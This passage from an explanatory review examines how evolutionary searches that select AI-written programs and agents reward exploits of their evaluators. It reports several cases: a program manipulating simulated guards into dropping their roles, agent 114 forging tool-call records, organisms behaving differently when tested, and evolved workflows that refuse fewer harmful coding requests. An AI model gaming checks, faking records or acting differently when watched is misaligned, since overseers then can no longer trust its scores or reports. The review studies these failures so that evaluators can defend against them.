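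Two other experiments used cheap language models in scoring programs. In one, programs played a guessing game in which they had to identify hidden mathematical functions. A program could pay to learn a function's value at one point, or pay more to put a simple question to a model that knew the function. Some wordings led the model to reveal the function, for example by naming it while discussing whether it was periodic. The highest-scoring programs came to be those that extracted the answer fastest. The researchers stopped this by treating any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "yes". But the model often answered incorrectly, and the final programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

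The other experiment was a logic puzzle with prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind three doors. Cheap language models played three guards, each with a different rule about when to lie. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that logically guarantee the $110 prize. These questions earned only $83 on average, because they were too convoluted for the models to follow reliably. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs told the guards to drop their assigned roles and answer truthfully, and earnings rose in steps to the full $110. The evaluator had undervalued a correct solution, so a manipulative one could score higher. The researchers do not report a fix for this loophole.

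### Older cases from digital evolution

Evolutionary searches exploited their evaluators long before language models wrote the variations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and many colleagues, collects anecdotes from researchers who had evolved programs and simulated creatures. When Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for speed, some became tall and rigid and briefly moved fast by falling over. A program-repair system compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and one variant deleted the file. Charles Ofria tested digital organisms in a separate environment to remove mutants that copied themselves faster. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received that environment's inputs, so the faster mutants survived. These cases show that exploits require neither a language model nor any understanding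 of the task, but they cannot show how common exploits are, because Lehman and colleagues chose them for being surprising.

### What selection adds to a model's tendency to cheat

A language model may cheat even if nothing selects for cheating, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring of many attempts makes a rare exploit much more likely to become the reported result. If one new variant in 100 contains an exploit, a search that creates 150 variants has a 78% chance of producing at least one. If that exploit earns a perfect score, the search will return it as the best variant. This happened with the program that skipped most of its task in the comparison by Oved and colleagues.

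Similarly, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behavior, says that errors in a score average out when the process that produces the candidates has no access to the score. But when a search optimizes the score, one rare region where it is wrong can be enough to make it unusable. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses a probability model to argue that heavy sampling has a related effect on training data for mathematical reasoning, because it makes rare solutions that fool a checker more likely to enter the data. Both effects can occur without heredity.

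The exploit can then spread as agents reproduce. Suppose a Darwin Gödel Machine archive holds 20 agents that score 0.3 without the exploit and one that scores 0.9 because it uses it, and none has children yet. Under the published rule for choosing parents, the exploiting agent has a 29% chance of being chosen next, compared with 5% if all agents were equally likely. If its first child inherits the exploit, there is a 38% chance that one of the two is chosen in the following round.

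The published cases provide only partial evidence of such spread. Agent 114 and the list with a false length are each single reports. Zhang and colleagues mention no descendants of Agent 114, and the system usually bars perfect scorers from becoming parents.

The guard puzzle comes closest to showing an exploit that built up over time, since successive programs refined the manipulation and scored higher. The guessing game probably shows something similar, because several of the best programs relied on the leak and differed in how quickly they used it. But neither account shows which programs descended from which, and the tricks could also have spread through AlphaEvolve's inspirations.

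In the guard puzzle, the initial idea of attacking the simulation instead of solving the puzzle within its rules came from the language model's notes. Selection then favored programs that did this well. None of these reports includes a control in which parents were chosen at random, so they cannot show how much selection added.

### Hidden checkers, stricter tests and human review

Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more frequent when agents could see the checking code, though they give no rates. Hiding the code seems to help, but agent 114 arose while the code was hidden. The instruction to leave the markers alone had also revealed that the markers existed. Recording tool calls outside the files that agents could edit would have been safer.

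The evidence for stricter verification is better. In the triangle problem, the impossible scores disappeared once the researchers closed the loophole, as expected if the scores came from exploiting it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* also describes loopholes that its researchers closed in advance. One task was to arrange cylinders so that each touched all the others. The search could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required all contacts to occur within a fixed cube. In a problem about polynomials, the evaluator sampled a limited number of points to save time, and the researchers later checked the results with more points.

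Strict checks can also rule out good solutions. In a problem about points and lines, ordinary computer arithmetic could not reliably determine whether a point lay exactly on a line, so the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates. This excluded some valid arrangements.

People can also inspect the variants. The change that produced agent 114 covers only a few dozen lines, and the archive records every such change along a lineage. AlphaEvolve's programs can exceed 1,000 lines, so the mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study relied more on pictures and the mathematical objects the programs produced. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry and found that its visualizations helped expose perfect scores that came from weak tests or scoring defects.

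Google DeepMind's interface for AlphaEvolve also uses a language model to look for known loopholes before an experiment starts. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it caught common ones, but that new exploits still emerged during the searches. They acknowledge that there is limited evidence that many of their tools work. Human reviewers are also likely to miss modest exploits, because a rise from 0.40 to 0.45 looks like ordinary progress, whereas an impossible area or a sudden perfect score prompts inspection.

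### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

A fixed evaluator keeps its loopholes for the whole search. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let the evaluators evolve too. The name refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each variant contains agents that perform a task, agents that judge the results, and a meta agent that can modify them all. The search chooses parents in the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. For writing scientific papers, it works as follows:

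1. For a period called an epoch, one reviewer judges all the writers and does not change.
2. Meanwhile, the search tests new reviewers on papers that people have already accepted or rejected. These human decisions are called the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer takes over only if it scores higher than the current one. The score is a cautious estimate, the fifth percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + right, 1 + wrong). A reviewer that is right about 52 of 57 papers gets about 0.83 instead of 0.91.
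4. If the reviewer changes, the search erases every result that depended on the old one, because mixing the judgments of two reviewers would confuse the choice of parents.

The search can also collect AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted and reward later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score then comes from accepting papers that people accepted, a quarter from rejecting papers that people rejected, and a quarter from rejecting the collected AI-written papers. A reviewer that accepted every paper or rejected every paper would score 0.5.

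Iacob and colleagues tested what happens without these replacements. The fixed reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writers' validation papers, although people had accepted only about half of the papers in the human dataset. It agreed with the human decisions 78% of the time. With replacement and the collected AI papers, the final reviewer agreed 95% of the time (with a margin of error of about 10 points), but still accepted about 90% of the writers' papers. The two acceptance rates are not directly comparable because each run used its own reviewer, but the final reviewer may still have been too lenient.

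A separate run with a stronger model produced a much harsher reviewer, which accepted 32% of the test papers in the human dataset and about 30% of the AI-written ones. A reviewer from a search with fixed evaluators had accepted AI papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The harsher reviewer was less accurate, agreeing with 80% of the human decisions instead of 88%. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human expert judged the AI papers. The extra objective could also reward a reviewer for recognizing machine-written prose, regardless of its quality.

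A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the writers from this run, compared with 21.8% for writers from the search with fixed evaluators. One of the four was the new system's own harsh reviewer, but the advantage remains without it, with average acceptance rates of 43.7% and 25.7%. Every judge was a language model, so the higher rates could mean that the papers were better or only that they appealed more to such judges.

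Programming allows a firmer check, because tests can show whether a change to the code works. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the search evolved a code reviewer alongside the coder, but the tests still scored the coder directly. The best coder solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search without an evolving reviewer. These figures are consistent with 23 and 21 tasks out of 28, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

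Most of the code reviewers were also too lenient. All but the last accepted between 82% and 100% of the failing code they judged. The last accepted only 21% of failing code, but also only 35% of working code. The search had created its best coder before this last reviewer, after three of the 11 replacements, so the last reviewer cannot have guided the search to that coder.

The team considers the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*. Iacob and colleagues also point out that the evaluators depend on the human decisions used as their anchor. The evaluators can drift if those decisions are biased or noisy, and even if the decisions are good, the evaluators learn only what they measure. Replacing the evaluator might not have stopped agent 114 either, because a new checker that relied on the same altered record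 could have missed the invented tool calls.

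## Held-out tests: which traits selection changed besides the score

Reading the code can reveal an exploit like agent 114's. Other side effects of selection are harder to see in the code, so researchers find them by testing evolved variants under conditions the search did not use, such as new tasks, a different base model or requests for harmful software.

### The winner's curse

The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks on which the search had scored it. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on the full benchmark of 225 tasks, it solved 30.7%. The original agent, which had not gone through selection, solved 14.0% of the 50 tasks and 14.2% of the full benchmark, so the smaller set was not easier for it.

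Some drop is normal because the highest of many noisy test scores tends to be too high. Economists call this bias the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth and pays too much. If every task is an independent trial, an agent with a true success rate of 30.7% would solve at least 19 of 50 tasks (38%) about one time in six. Among ten such agents, at least one would do so about 84% of the time.

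Overfitting could also explain the drop. The model that diagnoses an agent's failures reads logs from the selection tasks, so a new tool may suit the kinds of problems that happen to be common among those 50 tasks. This can happen even if the code contains no memorized answers.

The gap alone doesn't show whether the agent was lucky or overfitted. A lucky agent would do worse on a second attempt at the same 50 tasks, whereas an overfitted one would score about 38% again. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5, so ten repeats would cost less than $50. The three full runs that averaged 40.7% don't answer the question, because the score reported for each run is also its highest.

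The agent kept most of its gain on the full benchmark, improving by 16.5 points instead of 24. Even 16.5 may be slightly too high, because the full benchmark includes the 50 selection tasks. If the agent again solved 19 of those, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%, which is still twice the original agent's rate.

### Private tests in programming contests

Ordinary programs usually give more consistent results than agents, so a program's lower score on new tests is stronger evidence of overfitting. Pelleriti and colleagues checked for overfitting in EvoTrace, their dataset of search traces. Its contest problems come from AtCoder, a site that judges programs on private tests. The searches had access only to public scores. The researchers used the private tests to score each program that had set a new public record, then compared the last of these programs with the starting program.

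They report 30 combinations of framework and problem:

| Framework | Private rating rose | Did not move | Fell | Share of problems with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 0 | 5 | 3 | 38% |
| GEPA | 1 | 5 | 1 | 14% |
| OpenEvolve | 4 | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 0 | 2 | 33% |

Three of the nine losses exceeded 200 points. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but by these counts three did (EvoX, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve). The measure also treats any loss as overfitting. EvoX's three losses were 1, 3 and 45 rating points, and the first two are negligible.

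A few changes were very large. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. On another, OpenEvolve's lost 1,995. Changes this large may come from programs that crash or run out of time on some private inputs, rather than from constants that fit the public inputs slightly too closely. The results show that a higher public score is poor evidence of a better program on these problems, but there were too few runs to tell which framework overfits most.

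EvoTrace also records traits that the evaluators did not score. In the median run on mathematical tasks, the best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.70 times as many numbers. On contest problems, where the starting programs were already large, neither program length nor the count of numbers changed much. Selection may not have caused the growth, because the language model may tend to add code regardless. If selection favored length, parents with many retained offspring should have been longer than other programs available at the time.

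### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

An agent's code may work well only with the base model that ran it during the search. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the original agent and the best evolved agent from each benchmark on other models. The first row for each benchmark shows the model used in the search:

| Evolved on | Model in the test | Original agent | Evolved agent | Gain in points |
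|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that the improvements generalize across models. The evidence is good for the SWE-bench agent. Switching to the newer Claude model did not improve the original agent's score, but it raised the evolved agent's score by almost ten points, apparently because the original tools had limited the model's performance. The evolved agent's gain over the original was only a third as large with o3-mini as with the model used in the search, so part of the benefit depended on the Claude models.

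The Polyglot agent, by contrast, gained about three tasks out of 225 with the two Claude models, which could easily be chance. With o3-mini, evolution raised the agent to roughly the level that the original agent reached with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evolved code may therefore have made up for something that o3-mini did poorly with the original tools and the Claude models already did well.

The researchers also tested each evolved agent on the other's benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved there, so selection on Polyglot was hardly necessary for the gain. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the original agent. If that test covered 200 tasks, as the model tests did, the difference is nine tasks and could be chance. Judging by the original agent's scores, the base model also changed in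 each test, so a weak result could be due to the new benchmark or the new model.

Another search used only Polyglot's Python tasks. Its best agent still did far better than the original agent in other programming languages, though not quite as well as an agent from a search that used tasks in all the languages.

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence of general skill rather than overfitting. The results support this for the SWE-bench agent, which improved with three models and on a second benchmark, but not for the Polyglot agent, whose gains were clear only with o3-mini. Each result also comes from a single agent chosen for its high score, so the tests provide little evidence about how well improvements transfer across an archive.

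The better agents also cost more to run than the original, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. One likely reason for the higher cost is that some agents began attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt. The score didn't include cost, so selection didn't limit it. Giving the original agent the same number of attempts would show how much of the gain came from better tools and how much from extra computing.

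### Changes in safety without selection for safety

None of these tests measured whether the agents became more willing to do harm. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent's self-improvement leads to undesirable or harmful results. They tested agents that changed their model weights, memory, tools or workflow.

Despite the name, most of these experiments involved one agent that updated itself. Only the workflow experiment had a search that selected among competing variants, so only its result bears directly on selection:

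| What changed | Selection among variants | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Yes | Refusal of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Memory of coding strategies | No | Refusal of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory of customer reactions | No | Choices that harmed the user's or company's interests | 0% | 71.8% |
| Tools that the agent wrote | No | Unsafe handling of a later task | Not measured | 65.5% |

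The workflow search used AFlow, a system that tests different arrangements of calls to a language model and builds on promising ones. Shao and colleagues started with a workflow that wrote one answer to a programming problem, then ran AFlow for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, with the model Qwen2.5-72B. They then gave the original workflow and the best evolved one a separate set of requests for harmful code. The evolved workflow refused far less often and produced harmful code for 83.1% of the requests, compared with 54.4% for the original.

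The evolved workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three independent answers and had the model choose or combine them. In the final step of one example, the model preferred a full program that communicated with an attacker's server over a version that only printed text to simulate the communication. More detailed answers are often better on ordinary programming exercises, but here the preference for detail led to more harm.

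Extra attempts alone could explain most of the drop in refusals. If each of the three attempts independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time. A final step that chose an answer whenever there was one would therefore bring the refusal rate close to the observed 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so the close match may be partly coincidence.

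This differs from ordinary hitchhiking because the same change can raise the score and lower refusals. Biologists call it pleiotropy when one gene affects several traits. A pleiotropic effect is harder to remove than a hitchhiking trait, which can be removed without losing the useful change it came with. Shao and colleagues added a safety instruction to the final step, and refusals rose only to 13.1%. The experiment covers one evolved workflow and has no control search with randomly chosen parents, so it cannot show how often selection for programming skill has this effect.

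The single-agent experiments show that safety can change without competition between variants. In one, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary programming tasks from SWE-bench and saved the strategies it had learned. With these notes in its prompt, it refused only 54.4% of harmful requests. The comparison agent had no notes, so part of the effect may come from having any long text about programming in the prompt rather than from what the agent learned. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

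In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then changed abruptly. After it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The change could persist because the agent kept reading the same memory. In a population, a similar memory could also spread from parent to child.

Other models trained themselves on coding tasks they had written. Every one tested became less safe, and safety declined gradually in the two that were measured every ten training steps. The tool experiment is weaker evidence of change because Shao and colleagues report how often agents wrote or used tools unsafely, but not a rate from before the agents began making tools.

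### A shortcut that became unsafe

A different team from the Darwin Gödel Machine's examined selection more directly in a later study, *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They evolved programs that check permissions before carrying out protected actions. In each generation, a language model proposed two changed versions, often to lower running costs. Only versions that passed a full set of tests could replace the current program.

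A program can save money by storing the result of a permission check and repeating the check only when the user's access token changes version. This approach passed every initial test. After four generations, the researchers added a rule that let someone withdraw a permission at a higher level without changing the token. A program that relied on the stored result would then allow a forbidden action.

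The search ran 24 separate histories for each of three models. After the rule change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had improved were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to block permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. The original programs also remained correct because they checked permission on every request.

The selection rules were the same for all three models, so the difference came mainly from the changes each model wrote. The experiment shows that a trait can be harmless in every test used for selection and still become dangerous when conditions change. It does not show how often ordinary rule changes would cause such failures, because the new rule undermined exactly this kind of shortcut.

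A second experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents and updating the archive, along with parts of OpenEvolve. In 22 of 48 histories, selection by the old scores kept returning the same unsafe program for the rest of a 100-round search, even though the archive also contained a correct program. Without retesting, an archive can therefore preserve outdated scores as well as lucky ones.

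In a 60-round comparison, Zhang, Wang and colleagues updated the scores in half of the searches. On the original tests, no final program was unsafe after the update, compared with 22 of 48 without it. On combinations of events that the search had never used, 3 programs were unsafe with the update and 25 without it. Updating the scores prevented most of the unsafe programs, but programs could still fail in situations the tests didn't cover.

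When the researchers retested programs before using them as parents, but still chose the program to run by its old score, the number of unsafe programs in use did not fall. Retesting the program chosen to run eliminated these failures on the original tests, even when some parents remained unsafe. Another part of the study tried two stricter rules. One tested every candidate fully, and the other could also return to an older program that passed the current tests. These stricter rules produced only correct final programs and still saved more than 43% of running costs on average, so much of the efficiency gain was compatible with safety.

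### Adding safety to the score

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each new agent must pass, although its own benchmarks measured only capability. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) tried a version of this idea on scaffolds that make several calls to one base model, GPT-4o mini.

The search started from seven scaffolds designed by people. In each of 20 generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new ones by changing a parent or combining two. The system grouped scaffolds with similar names and code. A scaffold could become a parent if no other in its group was better on capability or safety without being worse on the other.

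For the safety score, a language model judged whether responses to manipulative prompts followed a set of principles. Rosser and Foerster ran separate searches with three measures of capability: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and GPQA (difficult science questions). They then tested scaffolds on new questions and measured helpfulness, which the search had not selected for, with a benchmark called TruthfulQA:

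| Capability test | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Safest starting scaffold | 71.4 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| DROP | Best overall | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | Safest starting scaffold | 79.2 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| MMLU | Best overall | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | Safest starting scaffold | 30.8 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| GPQA | Safest evolved scaffold | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
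| GPQA | Best overall | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4%, which *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites as evidence that scaffold design matters for safety. The figure is a relative increase over the safest starting scaffold, averaged across the three searches. In percentage points, the gains were 45.2, 43.6 and 8.4.

Selecting for safety lowered performance on DROP, where the chosen scaffold scored 9.4 points below the safest starting scaffold and 16 points below the most capable one. Rosser and Foerster's statement that capability stayed the same or improved is true only of the other two searches. The largest capability gain they report, 21% on GPQA, came from a scaffold that scored 39.2 on GPQA but only 57.6 for helpfulness. A different scaffold had the best overall results.

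Adding safety to the score also created a new exploit. The safest scaffold from the GPQA search scored 95.2 for safety because it gave trivial answers that the safety judge accepted, and its helpfulness fell to 49.6. The researchers excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best overall. They caught the exploit with a held-out measure, but only because they had anticipated that a search for safe answers might produce useless ones.

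The size of the safety gains is uncertain. In this experiment, a starting scaffold that assigns different roles to the model gave safe responses to 18.0% of prompts. In another experiment with the same benchmark, the same scaffold apparently did so for 53.6%, a difference far outside the margins of error. If the higher figure were correct, the improvement over the best starting scaffold would be smaller, and on GPQA it would disappear.

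That other experiment rewarded capability on DROP together with unsafe responses. After ten generations, the worst scaffold gave unsafe responses to 81.6% of prompts, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting scaffold. Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, but the 4.8-point difference is within the margin of error. The most capable scaffold from this search gave unsafe responses to only 26.0% of prompts, less often than any starting scaffold, so capability and harm evidently did not have to rise together.

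A third version of the search selected only for capability, and its scaffolds became slightly safer, if they changed at all. This is better evidence about selection than the single AFlow result, and it suggests that selecting for capability does not always reduce safety. But the two experiments used different models, tasks and safety tests. AFlow's search also tended to select a structure whose final step favored detailed answers. One of AgentBreeder's starting scaffolds took a vote among several answers, and it was not consistently safer or less safe than the one that wrote a single answer.

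### Causes of the changes

Further tests could separate the possible causes, and the published examples fit them to different degrees:

| Cause | What further tests should find | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The score falls when the variant repeats the same tasks | Possibly part of the Polyglot agent's drop |
| Overfitting | The score holds on the same tasks but falls on new ones | Contest programs whose private ratings fell sharply |
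| Hitchhiking trait | Removing the trait does not lower the score | None confirmed, but longer programs are a candidate |
| Side effect of a useful change | The trait returns whenever the useful change does | Fewer refusals after the AFlow search |
| General gain | The gain persists with new models and tasks | The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent |

No one has confirmed a hitchhiking trait that matters for safety, but such traits may not be rare, because researchers usually test only the best variant and the original. A difference between two agents cannot show whether a trait spread because of selection, by chance or because the language model kept adding it.

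Nobody seems to have run a safety test on every agent in the archive of a search that selected for capability. Researchers could use each agent's refusal rate in the Price equation to separate the effect of choosing parents from the effect of rewriting their code. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be a good place to start, because some of its agents make several attempts and choose the best, much like the AFlow workflow that rarely refused. Zhang and colleagues report no sign of harmful behavior, but they monitored only the agents' performance and code changes and did not test how the agents respond to harmful requests.

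Two controls are also missing. Repeating a search for capability several times would show whether the same safety changes recur, and the random-parent control would show whether those changes depend on selection. Researchers have also not compared parents and offspring across a whole archive on new tasks. That comparison would help show whether offspring inherit the general skill that the selection benchmark was meant to measure, or mostly skill at the benchmark itself.
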